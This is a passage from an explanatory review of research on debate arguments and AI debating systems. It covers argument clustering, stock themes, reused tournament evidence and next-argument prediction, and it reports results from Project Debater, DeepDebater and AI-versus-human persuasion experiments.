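So there are nine positions or seven, depending on who groups them. Grouping can change the count much more than this. When Bar-Haim and colleagues applied the program to product reviews with the setting they had used for debate arguments, about 90 percent of the comments on most topics ended up under one key point, and they had to make the setting stricter. A debater preparing to reply can sensibly treat two arguments as different if they need different answers. Statistics showing that three-strikes laws reduce crime would answer the claim that they don't, but not the complaint about judges' discretion.

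### Stock arguments that fit many motions

Debaters who have only minutes to prepare for an unfamiliar motion often use what they call *first principles*, stock arguments they have refined in earlier debates. One is that banning a product creates a black market, which makes the product more dangerous and attracts criminals. A debater can use this argument against a ban on pornography or in favour of legalising the organ trade, but it's not much use in a debate on polygamy.

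Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019), in *Argument Invention from First Principles*, compiled a list of such themes. Two annotators looked at 100 motions and proposed about 60 themes, which the researchers reduced to 37. Each theme has two opposing claims. Under freedom of choice, for instance, one side claims that people have a right to make their own choices, including bad ones, and the other claims that society must protect people from bad choices. The annotators then tried the list on 589 new motions, and 85 percent fitted at least one theme. Across all 689 motions the figure was 87 percent, with an average of 1.95 themes per motion.

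The broadest themes account for much of this. A theme called conservatism, on whether to keep a system that works or try something new, fitted 211 motions. Another, on whether to fix something flawed or get rid of it, fitted 207. But 32 of the 37 themes each fitted fewer than a tenth of the motions.

Bilu and colleagues also built programs that pick themes for a motion. When they combined the programs and used them only on the half of the motions where confidence was highest, the top choice was right 86 percent of the time. Without the three most general themes, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for always choosing the most common remaining theme. A program can therefore do much of this first step, naming a line of argument that suits the motion, with a fixed list and no deep understanding of the subject.

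To test whether debaters use these themes, Bilu and colleagues used 184 speeches they had recorded for earlier research. Annotators heard and read each speech and judged whether it contained the claims that the list suggested for its motion. They found at least one claim for the speaker's side in 87 percent of the speeches. But the speaker stated a claim explicitly in only 10 percent of the speeches, and in the other speeches with a match, the annotators thought the claim was implied. Without the three most general themes, 62 percent of the speeches contained a claim from the list. The 62 percent figure is more informative, because almost any speech for abolishing something implies that it's time to try something new.

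### Evidence that tournament teams reuse

American policy debaters argue about the same broad resolution for a year, so they have time to build up a stock of evidence. Each piece of evidence, called a *card*, consists of an excerpt from a published source, a citation, a short summary of what the excerpt is supposed to prove, and highlighting on the words to read aloud. Teams post their cards on a public website, OpenCaseList, so that opponents can prepare. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 3.5 million documents from this site, covering policy debate and two other American formats from 2014 to 2022.

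Much of this material is repeated. Roush and colleagues started with 2,634,023 cards that had complete records and used a program to remove those whose read-aloud text was nearly identical to another's. This left 692,989 cards, so each distinct card appeared 3.8 times on average. By these counts, 73.7 percent of the cards were repeats, although Roush and colleagues report 77.4 percent.

Roush and colleagues point out that some repeats come from different debaters reading the same card. Others may come from one team reading the same card in many rounds. The totals don't separate the two, and doing so has become harder. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the website that hosts the dataset, withdrew it because people could identify individual debaters from its records. The version that returned in July no longer lists the team, school, tournament or round, so a researcher would have to get those details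 from OpenCaseList itself.

Even when different teams share cards, they may not have found them independently. They can copy what opponents post, and many cards come from summer camps that prepare students for the season. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) had already compiled 187,386 distinct pieces of evidence, mostly from such camps, and 31,353 documents appear in both collections. A forecaster could therefore predict many of a team's cards by looking up what the team has already posted, without judging whether the arguments are good.

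The collection is weaker evidence that there are few positions. It covers 68 topics, with about 10,000 distinct cards per topic. The number of positions must be much smaller, because debaters file many cards under one heading, such as "Oil Disadvantage", and often write the summary first and then look for a source that fits. But removing duplicate cards doesn't show how many headings there are, since two teams can make the same case from different articles.

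Bar-Haim and colleagues counted the positions in crowd arguments, but neither Roush and colleagues nor Bilu and colleagues did the same for tournament speeches. The check on 184 recorded speeches comes closest, but the annotators only looked for claims already on the list and did not write down what else the speakers argued. A proper count would need every position from many speeches on the same motion.

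### Longer arguments and rarer ones

The crowd's arguments averaged about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A single sentence usually has room for only one point, and people may write the most obvious one. *ARGCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) therefore uses longer arguments, averaging 197 tokens, from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where someone explains an opinion and others try to change it. One language model extracted key points and another matched them to the arguments. The average was 2.80 key points per argument, against 0.76 in an expanded version of IBM's dataset. The researchers checked 300 of the arguments by hand and judged most of the matches correct. In a separate check, they found that the extraction had missed at least one key point in about 16 percent of arguments.

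A longer argument can contain more points without adding any new ones to the debate. Suppose a side has seven possible points and each writer picks three at random. Two writers will then share at least one point 89 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent if each picks only one. But if the side has 30 possible points, two writers who each pick three will share at least one only 28 percent of the time. So whether long arguments converge more or less than short ones depends on how many possible points the side has.

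The Reddit data can't show how long that list is. It has 12,262 arguments on 3,131 topics, fewer than four per topic counting both sides, and there are usually more key points than arguments. With so few arguments per topic, another argument could easily add a new point. The writers are also answering each other, so they don't choose their points independently.

IBM's data may also make opinion look more uniform than it is. Van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, note that the dataset leaves out key points with few matching arguments. They compared it with comments from a public consultation on COVID-19 policy and with arguments from debate websites. In each collection, they searched the arguments under the less popular key points for noun phrases that never occurred under the popular ones. Such phrases made up 17 percent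 of the total in IBM's data, 40 percent on the debate websites and 64 percent in the consultation. So rare arguments in the last two collections often cover things that the common ones don't. However, the consultation sample had only 200 arguments, and in a sample that small many phrases will occur only once whatever people are saying.

Programs that match arguments to key points also tended to do worse when van der Meer and colleagues kept only the rarest key points. One exception, a program trained partly on the debate-website data, did almost as well on rare points from those sites as on common ones. In general, though, automatic counts are least reliable for rare arguments, which are the ones that would make a list longer. Bar-Haim and colleagues had also removed low-rated arguments before starting, and arguments that matched no key point tended to have lower ratings. Without that filter,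 the debater's list would probably have covered a smaller share of the crowd's arguments.

A list of arguments can cover three-quarters of what people say and still leave out many of the different arguments they make. This matters little for summarising public opinion, but a debater can be caught unprepared by a single argument that wasn't on the list.

### Common arguments and strong arguments

When ordinary people make short arguments on a motion, they use only a few different positions, if we group those positions broadly. How much people overlap in the positions they use varies widely, even between two sides of the same motion. Tournament debaters also share stock themes and evidence, but they also prepare under similar constraints and copy from each other.

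How often people use an argument does not show how strong it is. In the study with the debater's key points, arguments that matched a key point had an average quality rating of 0.84, against 0.75 for those that matched none. But the unmatched arguments were also shorter, and readers may give higher ratings to points they have heard before. Formal measures of an argument's strength have also predicted poorly which arguments people choose. In the homeschooling example, 61 arguments said that children need school to develop social skills and only 9 said that schools give a better education, but finding out which claim is better supported would require studying the children.

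## How well a human debater's next argument can be predicted

A program can guess a speaker's next argument much better than chance, but the best evidence for this comes from phone calls and student chats, not competitive debates. IBM's researchers showed that debaters usually make some of the claims a program lists before they speak. There is very little evidence that a program can imitate a particular debater's choices. Only contests against people can show whether a program can match a debater's results.

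### Guessing what someone will say next

In *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2015), Rosenfeld and Kraus recorded which arguments people chose in three settings. Their extended version, *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2016), adds a fourth experiment and more comparisons.

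In the simplest setting, 64 American online workers and 78 Israeli students read six short scenarios. In one, someone tells their spouse they should buy an SUV, and the spouse replies that it's too expensive. Participants chose from four options for what the first person should say next: good car loans are available, interest rates on car loans will be high, SUVs are safe, or taxes on SUVs are high.

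The second setting was a collection of American phone calls from the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 33 of them people discussed capital punishment, and in 31 they discussed whether a judge or a jury should decide sentences. An annotator turned each call into a sequence of arguments, averaging seven per call, from a list of 30 on capital punishment or 20 on sentencing. In the third setting, 144 Israeli students chatted in pairs about whether to get a flu vaccination. They could use only arguments from a list of 40, half for vaccination and half against.

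For each topic, the researchers drew a map of which arguments support or attack which others. They measured how closely two arguments are related by the number of steps between them on the map. They then trained programs to predict the next argument from:

- the last two arguments each person had used, and who had spoken last
- which side the person leaned towards
- how closely the person's earlier arguments had followed what came before
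- how often the person had backed up their own earlier points when they could
- how strong the person's earlier arguments were, by two formal measures

Across the six scenarios, including the SUV questionnaire, the best program learned from five of a person's choices and predicted the sixth correctly 72 percent of the time for Americans and 78 percent for Israelis. Always guessing the most popular option would have been right for 41 percent of the Americans' choices. A program trained only on Americans predicted about 76 percent of the Israelis' choices correctly, so the two groups must have chosen in similar ways.

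For the conversations, the researchers trained a program on all but one of the discussions of a topic, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every discussion. The program ranked every argument on the list by how likely the person was to use it next. On capital punishment, the argument the person used was among the top three 71 to 76 percent of the time, depending on how far into the conversation the predictions began. The other two topics gave very similar results.

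### What a top-three score is worth

A top-three prediction counts as correct if any of its three guesses is right, so a score of 76 percent is more impressive when the list of possible arguments is longer. Three random guesses would succeed half the time on a list of 6 arguments and 30 percent of the time on a list of 10. The real lists had 20 to 40 arguments, so random guesses would have succeeded between 7.5 and 15 percent of the time.

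Random guessing is easy to beat, though. Rosenfeld and Kraus also tried a simple rule that predicts whichever argument most often follows the person's last one in other conversations. They compared the methods by *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average score across predictions, where a prediction scores 1 if the right argument is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

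| Topic | Arguments on the list | Three random guesses | Mean reciprocal rank, random order | Simple rule | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or jury | 20 | 15% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Capital punishment | 30 | 10% | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Flu vaccination | 40 | 7.5% | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The program clearly beat the simple rule. But if the right argument was in its top three at least 71 percent of the time and its average score was 0.48, its first guess on capital punishment can't have been right more than about 35 percent of the time. A debater who prepared only for that guess would usually have prepared for the wrong argument.

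An even simpler method, which didn't learn from any conversations, ranked arguments by how directly they bore on the last argument or on the topic. It put the right one in the top three 57 percent of the time, averaged over the phone calls and chats, so training added only about 15 to 20 percentage points. This fits Glazer and Rubinstein's finding that many students answered Bangkok with Manila, since in both cases people tended to reply with something close to the last point.

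Some of the program's correct predictions were also easy to make, because when a person used two arguments in a row, the second always supported the first. Accuracy rose to between 88 and 91 percent in those cases, so it must have been lower than the overall figure for replies to the other person, which are the moves a debater most needs to predict.

The program also did not have to understand speech. The annotator had already matched everything to the list, so the right answer was always on the list. Suppose a list covers 72.5 percent of the arguments people make, as the professional debater's key points did for the crowd's arguments, and a program puts the right item in its top three for 76 percent of those. The program would anticipate only about 55 percent of all arguments.

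It's unclear whether competitive debaters would be easier or harder to predict. Nobody in these conversations had to defend a side, and 22 percent of the participants used arguments that contradicted each other. In the SUV scenario, about 35 percent chose the argument about high taxes, which helps the spouse who thinks the car is too expensive. A tournament debater would almost never argue for the opposing side, so a forecaster who knew the debater's side could rule out many of the options. But debaters also have a reason to surprise their opponents, and where the best strategy is to choose among arguments at random, a forecaster can at most know how likely each one is.

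### Why the justified arguments weren't the popular ones

The same experiments tested whether people choose the logically strongest arguments. Formal argumentation theory defines strength independently of who wins. Roughly, an argument is *justified* if no argument on the map attacks it, or if every argument that attacks it is defeated by a justified argument. Rosenfeld and Kraus used three standard versions of this definition, which can give different results when arguments attack each other in a circle.

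In the SUV scenario, the argument about car loans fails under all three versions, because the point about high interest rates attacks it and nothing attacks the point about interest rates. The other three options survive. Yet the loan argument was the most popular choice, with 37 percent.

Over all six scenarios, participants chose a justified argument 67 percent of the time. That figure overstates how well the theory predicts their choices, because every scenario had more than one justified option. A forecaster who guessed one of them would have been right only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing at random and 43 percent for guessing the most popular option. The theory did worse in the phone calls, where people used justified arguments about as often as they would have by choosing at random. Between 41 and 43 percent of the arguments they used were justified, depending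 on the definition, compared with 40 percent of all the arguments on the capital punishment list and 50 percent of those on the sentencing list.

This may be partly because the map includes replies that nobody has made yet. A person who suggests a car loan may hope that the spouse won't think of interest rates, and a debater can gain from an argument that has a good answer if the opponent has no time to give it. But when Rosenfeld and Kraus repeated the analysis using only the arguments that came up in each conversation, the share of people whose arguments would all survive together rose only from about a third to about half at best, so unmade replies can't fully explain the result.

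The definition also leaves out most of what people mean by a strong argument, including whether its claims are true, how good the evidence is, and how much the point matters. Someone buying a car may care far more about safety than about interest rates, but the map wouldn't show this. An argument can also count as justified only because the researchers didn't include a reply to it. If they had added that some dealers offer interest-free loans, for example, the argument about interest rates would have failed.

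These results suggest that working out which arguments survive attack is a poor way to predict what debaters will say, although the participants weren't skilled debaters. The results don't show that people ignore the quality of arguments. If "logically strongest" means something more than surviving attack, a forecaster has to define it before seeing which arguments debaters choose. Otherwise, any popular argument can count as strong after the fact.

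A more flexible measure of strength, which scores each argument based on its supporters and attackers, was among the most useful information for prediction in the questionnaire but much less useful in the phone calls and chats. The program used the average score of a person's earlier choices to predict the next one, so a habit of choosing weak arguments could be as informative as a habit of choosing strong ones. The measure's usefulness in the questionnaire therefore doesn't mean that people preferred arguments with high scores.

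### What happened when people saw the predictions

Rosenfeld and Kraus then used their predictions to advise people during new chats about flu vaccination. These chats were free-form, and an expert matched what people typed to the list of 40 arguments. One person in each pair saw three suggestions after every argument. The researchers compared nine ways of choosing the suggestions, with 17 chats for each.

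Random suggestions matched 10 percent of the arguments that the advised person used, close to the 7.5 percent expected if people ignored them. Suggestions based on argumentation theory did little better, at 11 percent. Suggesting the three arguments closest to the last argument matched 47 percent, while the trained program's top three matched only 26 percent. The best method combined two predicted arguments with the closest remaining one and matched 62 percent. All 17 people who used it said it had helped them.

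The 26 percent is surprisingly low, because if the program had predicted these chats as well as the earlier ones, people who ignored its suggestions would still have used one of its top three arguments about three-quarters of the time. Perhaps a program trained on chats with a fixed list of arguments couldn't predict free-form ones. Rosenfeld and Kraus suggest instead that people found the predicted arguments trite and didn't want to seem unoriginal. If so, showing people a prediction can make it false. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it included only 17 chats.

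The advisers looked only one move ahead, and they were designed to satisfy their users, not to help them win. Rosenfeld and Kraus deferred work on persuasion, in which an adviser would have to find the more convincing argument.

### How Project Debater prepared for a speech

IBM's Project Debater could prepare many claims in advance, wait for the opponent's speech and answer the claims that came up, so it didn't need to guess the next argument.

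Lavee, Orbach and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Effective Rebuttal*, tested news articles as a source of such claims. For each of 200 motions, a program searched billions of sentences from these articles, ranked sentences by how likely they were to contain a relevant claim, extracted the claim and worked out which side it supported. The researchers dropped claims that were long or contained names, because a speaker was unlikely to make exactly the same point. This left an average of 12.2 claims per speech.

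Nine expert debaters recorded 400 speeches, and annotators checked which expected claims each speaker had made. The debaters made 34.7 percent of these claims, but stated only 5.6 percent explicitly. One expected claim was that compulsory voting is undemocratic. A speaker who said so in almost those words made the claim explicitly, while a speaker who argued that people have a right not to vote only implied it.

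At least one expected claim came up in 87.3 percent of the speeches, but the long lists made this likely. If each of 12 claims had an independent 34.7 percent chance of coming up, more than 99 percent of speeches would contain at least one. Lavee and colleagues measured the share of listed claims that debaters used, which was 34.7 percent, but not the share of debaters' arguments that were on the list. A team preparing for an opponent would most want to know the second figure.

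Claims can also come from stock arguments that fit many motions. For *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019), Orbach, Bilu and colleagues asked an experienced debater to write claims that come up in many debates, with a reply to each. One claim is that we need to protect the weakest members of society, and the reply is that a fair society also trusts people to look after themselves. The debater wrote these without seeing the 50 test motions. After editing, the collection had 55 claims, about 25 of which were relevant to the average motion.

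The researchers then looked for these claims in 200 four-minute speeches by 14 speakers. They already had results from the same speeches for iDebate's points about each specific motion.

| Source of the claims | Claims expected per speech | Claims made per speech | Share made | Speeches with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.2 | 4.2 | 34.7% | 87.3% |
| iDebate | 4.4 | 1.8 | 41% | 86.5% |
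| General-purpose list | 16.2 | 6.7 | 41% | 100% |

So debaters were as likely to make claims written by someone who had never seen the motion as claims written specifically for it. But most of the matches were again implied, and debaters explicitly stated only 7 percent of the general claims. Some of the general claims were also very broad. For instance, the claim that a proposal will harm others could apply to all 50 motions.

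Detecting the claims in a speech was harder than predicting them. In the news-article study, the best method scored a claim the speaker had made above one the speaker hadn't made only slightly more than 60% of the time. Current language models would probably do better than these 2019 programs. However, Orbach and colleagues found that a program could do well without looking at the speech, by predicting the claims that speakers had made most often on other motions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of the speech's claims that are found, this method scored 0.78, while a program that compared the claims with the speech's text scored 0.64.

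This success depended on a few frequently predicted claims. In the highest-scoring fifth of its predictions, 83 percent were right, but the same five claims made up 77 percent of that group. A system that relied on these predictions would have a response in almost every debate, but its responses would be much the same each time.

Annotators read 103 of the prepared replies alongside speeches containing the matching claims and judged 87 percent to be plausible responses. Plausibility is a low standard, and an audience may well prefer a reply that deals with the details of what the opponent said. The failures could be obvious. One reply was that governments have obligations to their citizens, in a debate about whether football should introduce goal-line technology. IBM used a more elaborate version of this system in the debate against Natarajan.

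### Modelling the opponent's argument

A system can also wait for the opponent's argument and look for its weakest part. Alshomary (2023), in *Audience-Aware Argument Generation*, built programs that infer an argument's main point and weak premises, then use them to write a counterargument. In one of his examples, someone opposes preschool subsidies because the money should go to things like health care, and because subsidies don't guarantee that parents will send their children. A reply can dispute the conclusion by arguing that preschool deserves the money more. It can also dispute the premise about attendance with evidence that subsidies do raise it, or accept that premise but deny that it justifies the conclusion.

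Alshomary found that the programs wrote more effective counterarguments when they used the inferred information. But he was trying to get the programs to write good counterarguments, not to predict the ones people would make.

A debater who wants to plan further ahead has to consider how the opponent would respond to each of these replies. With 40 arguments and no repeats, there are more than two million possible sequences of four. Predicting the opponent's responses greatly reduces the number of sequences to consider. If a planner considers only the three most likely responses each time the opponent speaks, any one plan has 27 branches after three of the opponent's turns. But if the actual response is among those three 76 percent of the time, and errors are independent from turn to turn, the debate will stay on one of those branches only 44 percent of the time.

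*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) presents TreeDebater, a language-model system that plans in this way. Before a debate, it builds a *rehearsal tree* for each side, containing claims, evidence and predicted attacks. During the debate, it records what both sides say in a *debate flow tree*, which helps it identify, for instance, when a reply to one of the opponent's attacks can also damage the opponent's main claim.

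The researchers checked how many of the points made in debates had already appeared in the rehearsal trees. The trees for both sides helped, because a side's new claims often appeared in its opponent's tree as expected attacks on the opponent's own claims. The opponent could easily have prepared for them. The flow tree also led the system to choose more varied moves, closer to the strategies of human experts. But a system can attack and defend in the same pattern as an expert while making different points. Success at anticipating another language model would also be weak evidence that a system can anticipate people, because similar models may produce similar arguments.

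### Imitating a particular debater

In their fourth experiment, Rosenfeld and Kraus tested whether a program could use a person's past arguments to help predict how they would argue about a new topic. They had 150 students and Intel employees discuss compulsory voting, legal gambling and flu vaccination, with a month between discussions and a different partner each time. The program learned from discussions of two of the topics, including the person's own, and then predicted that person's choices on the third.

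The program hadn't learned from the arguments on the new topic, so it predicted features of the next argument: its formal strength, how close it would be to the discussion so far, and whether it would support the person's earlier points. The researchers then picked the three arguments on the new topic that best fitted these predictions. The right argument was among them only 12 percent of the time, even though the researchers had tuned the matching on the topic they were testing. In the earlier experiments, choosing arguments close to the last one, with no information about the person, had been right 57 percent of the time.

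Perhaps people don't keep the same style of argument across topics. Rosenfeld and Kraus also mention that some participants found the topics boring and didn't pay much attention. But the method may have missed what makes someone recognisable, because a few numbers about strength and closeness can't show that a speaker loves historical examples or always brings up the cost. A language model that reads the person's past speeches could use such habits.

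In the questionnaire, by contrast, information about the person helped a lot. Accuracy for the Americans rose from 42 percent when the program had one of a person's other choices to 72 percent when it had five. But the program also had other people's answers to the same question. Records of other people arguing about the motion may therefore be more useful than records of the debater arguing about something else. Neither may help much with a motion that debaters first see fifteen minutes before they speak.

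The blogger who simulated his Cambridge Union debate beforehand tried to do something harder, which was to reproduce a whole debate among named speakers. In *debate simulation*, he says he worked with Bharath Anantham, a former army roommate he calls the top-ranked debater in the world. They wanted debaters to learn something new from the simulation about how the debate would go.

This is a builder's account of his own project, so it can't replace an independent test. The experiment he cites as the strongest support for his approach measured whether debates between AI systems help judges find the right answer, not whether a simulated speaker argues like the real one.

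A better test would save two sets of simulated speeches before the debate, then compare both with each speaker's actual arguments. The first set would be generated using the speakers' identities, and the second using only the motion and the sides. If both sets predicted the same number of arguments, imitation of the individual speakers would not explain the first set's accuracy.

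## How AI systems have performed against human debaters

Researchers have tested AI systems against human debaters in live debates, written debates, simulated tournament rounds and private conversations. An AI system lost to a champion debater in 2019, while AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters in experiments that began in late 2025. It is hard to measure how much the systems improved because the contests changed too.

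### Project Debater's loss in 2019

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012 and built it from many separate programs, not a single language model. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it prepared a speech. Once it had the motion, it searched an index of about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on both sides. It added stock arguments, quotations and analogies from a collection that people had written or edited. It then removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template, paragraph by paragraph.

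In tests on 78 motions, less than 14 percent of the system's words were spent restating and answering opposing claims. This count includes opening speeches, which had nothing to answer, but most of what the system said would still have been the same against any opponent.

On 11 February 2019 in San Francisco, IBM's Project Debater argued against Harish Natarajan that preschool should be subsidised. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a two-minute closing statement. IBM chose the topic, according to Government Technology's *Human bests IBM's Project Debater AI in public showdown*, but Slonim and colleagues say they had never used this motion to train the system.

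VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) reported that the system argued that preschool helps poor children, prepares them for success and reduces crime. It cited research organisations and called helping the less fortunate a moral obligation. Natarajan said the money could do more for the most disadvantaged if the government spent it elsewhere. He also said that subsidies don't address the root causes of poverty and are a "politically motivated giveaway" to middle-class families, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). He could argue this without disputing the system's evidence that preschool works.

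Natarajan won the swing vote. He gained 17 percentage points and the system lost the same 17, with 8 percent of the audience undecided both before and after. VentureBeat called this a draw because it counted that single shift as 17 percent changing their minds on each side. The swing vote may still exaggerate how much better Natarajan spoke, because the system started with so little room to gain.

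Although the audience moved towards the human debater's side, more of them said the system had better enriched their knowledge of the topic. The vote on that question was 58 percent to 20, as the student newspaper Felix reported in *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019).

Some debate coaches had a similar impression. Sarah Partlow-Lefèvre, director of debate at Idaho State University, told Inside Higher Ed that the system resembled a novice who had gathered all the information "but didn't know how to use it". She also thought it struggled to keep to a consistent policy position. Scott Varda, a debate coach at Baylor University, found it impressive but felt it lacked creativity and missed nuances.

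To test the system on more than one debate, Slonim and colleagues had crowd workers read opening speeches on the 78 motions without knowing who or what had written them. The system scored well above the other automatic methods, including GPT-2, an early language model, but significantly below expert human debaters.

The same crowd workers also read three speeches per motion, first one from the system, then a human speech opposing the motion, then another from the system. On 50 of the 78 motions, they gave the system an average of at least 4 out of 5 for a "decent performance". However, the human speech was originally a reply to another person, so it didn't respond to what the system had said. The system also made mistakes that no human debater would make, such as including arguments about livestock on a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination.

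Slonim and colleagues concluded that debate was territory "in which humans still prevail". They also thought a machine was unlikely to win a debate with a strategy people couldn't follow, as it might in a board game, because people decide the winner.

### Written debates against experienced debaters

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a general-purpose language model that needs none of Project Debater's specialized components. Its 51.2 percent win rate in the experiment by Belluzzo and colleagues can't be a share of 100 debates, so it is presumably a share of individual raters' verdicts. With five raters per debate, there were 500 verdicts, and the model would have won 256. Even if all 500 were independent, the margin of error would be more than four percentage points, so the model could be slightly better or slightly worse than the humans.

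The model ranked sixth by average score, behind five of the 20 human debaters. The humans averaged only five debates each, so a couple of generous or harsh raters could have moved a person several places. The model also ranked higher than its win rate would suggest. Perhaps its lead on clarity, confidence and formality raised its average score without convincing raters that it had won.

The model scored about the same as the humans on convincingness, evidence and originality. But a high originality score doesn't mean that it found arguments other debaters would have missed, because a rater who reads only one debate on a motion can't know which arguments usually come up.

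Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that side was the model or a human. The winning side may have persuaded them, or they may have named whichever side they had come to agree with.

### Policy debate with an automated judge

In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) criticised Project Debater's format as short and simplified. They built DeepDebater for American policy debate, in which each side gives four speeches and must support its claims with published evidence. The system uses many copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to propose arguments, search for evidence and criticise each other's drafts. The evidence comes from OpenDebateEvidence, a collection of published excerpts that human teams have used at tournaments.

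Policy debate has a conventional set of moves, and DeepDebater has a separate group of agents for each. The affirmative side proposes a plan and tries to show that there is a serious problem, that nothing is already solving it and that the plan would. The negative side has several standard answers:

- the plan falls outside the resolution, or breaks some rule of debate
- the plan would cause a new and terrible problem
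- a different plan would be better
- the plan rests on bad philosophical or ethical assumptions

DeepDebater can also attack the affirmative's evidence directly. Its designers told it to make the kinds of moves that humans make, and it supports them with cards that humans found. Choosing among more than three million cards and fitting them together is still difficult, but the system's success doesn't show that it would have come up with these moves without instruction.

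Roush and colleagues tested DeepDebater in 20 simulated rounds. In ten, it argued the negative against a human-written affirmative case, and in the other ten it argued the affirmative against a human-written negative case. Gemini, Google's language model, judged the transcripts and picked DeepDebater as the winner in 17 of the 20 rounds, or 85 percent. Its written decisions often cited the quality and density of the evidence and the point-by-point replies as strengths.

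When two other language models judged the same transcripts, DeepDebater's win rate was 80 percent with Claude and 83 percent with GPT-4.1, although 83 percent of 20 rounds is not a whole number. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's model. But all three judges may favour the sort of text language models write, and no human judged a complete round.

Five coaches, each with more than ten years' experience, judged parts of the cases. They compared three of the system's advantages (arguments that a plan would have some good effect) with three written by people, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the system's advantages averaged 4.32 for quality and the human ones 3.65. The system also scored higher for factual accuracy and for summarising its evidence faithfully. This is better evidence than the simulated rounds, but it covers only six arguments. Roush and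 colleagues picked the human ones at random from the collection, so they may not represent the best that human debaters can do.

### Persuading without showing understanding

Language models' verdicts on debates can differ a lot from people's. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, five professional annotators and four language models from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1) assessed 51 debates. In 38 of the debates, a person who was not a professional debater argued against an AI system, and in the rest, two AI systems argued with each other.

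The annotators gave 39 percent of the debates to the first player and 37 percent to the second, and called the rest draws. The language models judging the debates gave the second player, which was always an AI system, 62 percent on average and almost never called a draw. The models picked the side whose arguments they had given more points as the winner only 55 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the annotators. The annotators didn't agree closely with one another on the winners, so their verdicts can't be treated as reliably correct.

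The same experiments addressed whether a system has to understand a debate to persuade people. In 28 of the debates, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, followed a set of rules about when to assert, question, challenge or withdraw a claim. About three of its opponents (11 percent) said they had changed their minds. The annotators thought the human had won 44 percent of these debates.

The four models that assessed the transcripts often failed to recognise that an argument had supporting reasons when the annotators saw that it did. The researchers conclude that language models can argue persuasively without being able to show that they understand what makes up an argument.

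But the study used different models for debating and assessing, to avoid a model's bias towards its own text, so it did not show that a single model could persuade people while failing to understand the debate. A model might also do badly because it misread the marking instructions. GPT-4o agreed moderately well with the annotators on some questions, such as whether an argument's reasons were relevant. The results are a reason to distrust automated verdicts from models of that period, but they are weak evidence about how well the newest models understand a debate.

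### Elite debaters in private conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 18,978 conversations in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Their AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, some of whom had competed at world championship level. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. Each held about five practice conversations but did not learn how persuasive they had been.

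The other participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. This matters because *The Thin Line* found that people were more critical of an argument when they knew or suspected it came from an AI system.

Two statistical models of the same contest estimate the AI systems' lead over the elite debaters at 4.6 and 6.0 percentage points. The model that gives 6.0 estimates the AI systems' effect separately for each study, so it compares the debaters only with AI conversations from their own study.

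Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. That figure is comparable with the earlier 6.0, which comes from the same statistical model, rather than with the 4.6. On that comparison, the gap narrowed by about two points, although some of the difference could be due to chance or to changes between the studies.

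No individual human persuader outperformed the AI systems' average. The researchers measured little difference in persuasiveness among the elite debaters, but with only about 18 conversations per debater in the first study, they might well have missed modest differences.

The AI systems replied in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds on average to send a much shorter message. To measure the effect of these differences, the researchers tested a constrained version of the AI at the same time as the coached debaters. Its replies were about 55 words long and arrived after about 92 seconds. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI and as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points).

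Language models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. The next day's target was (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations completed. For example, if the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through, its new target is (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words. This matched the average length of the messages, but individual AI messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

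The AI systems were also 5.9 points more persuasive than 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

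### Why more claims may persuade more people

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won because they could fit more information into a conversation. The researchers used an automated process to extract every fact-checkable claim and check it with a web search. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12.

The researchers compared this count, which they call *claim density*, with persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups (*R*² = 0.89), and the relationship was just as close among the human groups alone. After controlling for claim density, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Claim density was also more closely related to persuasiveness than word count was.

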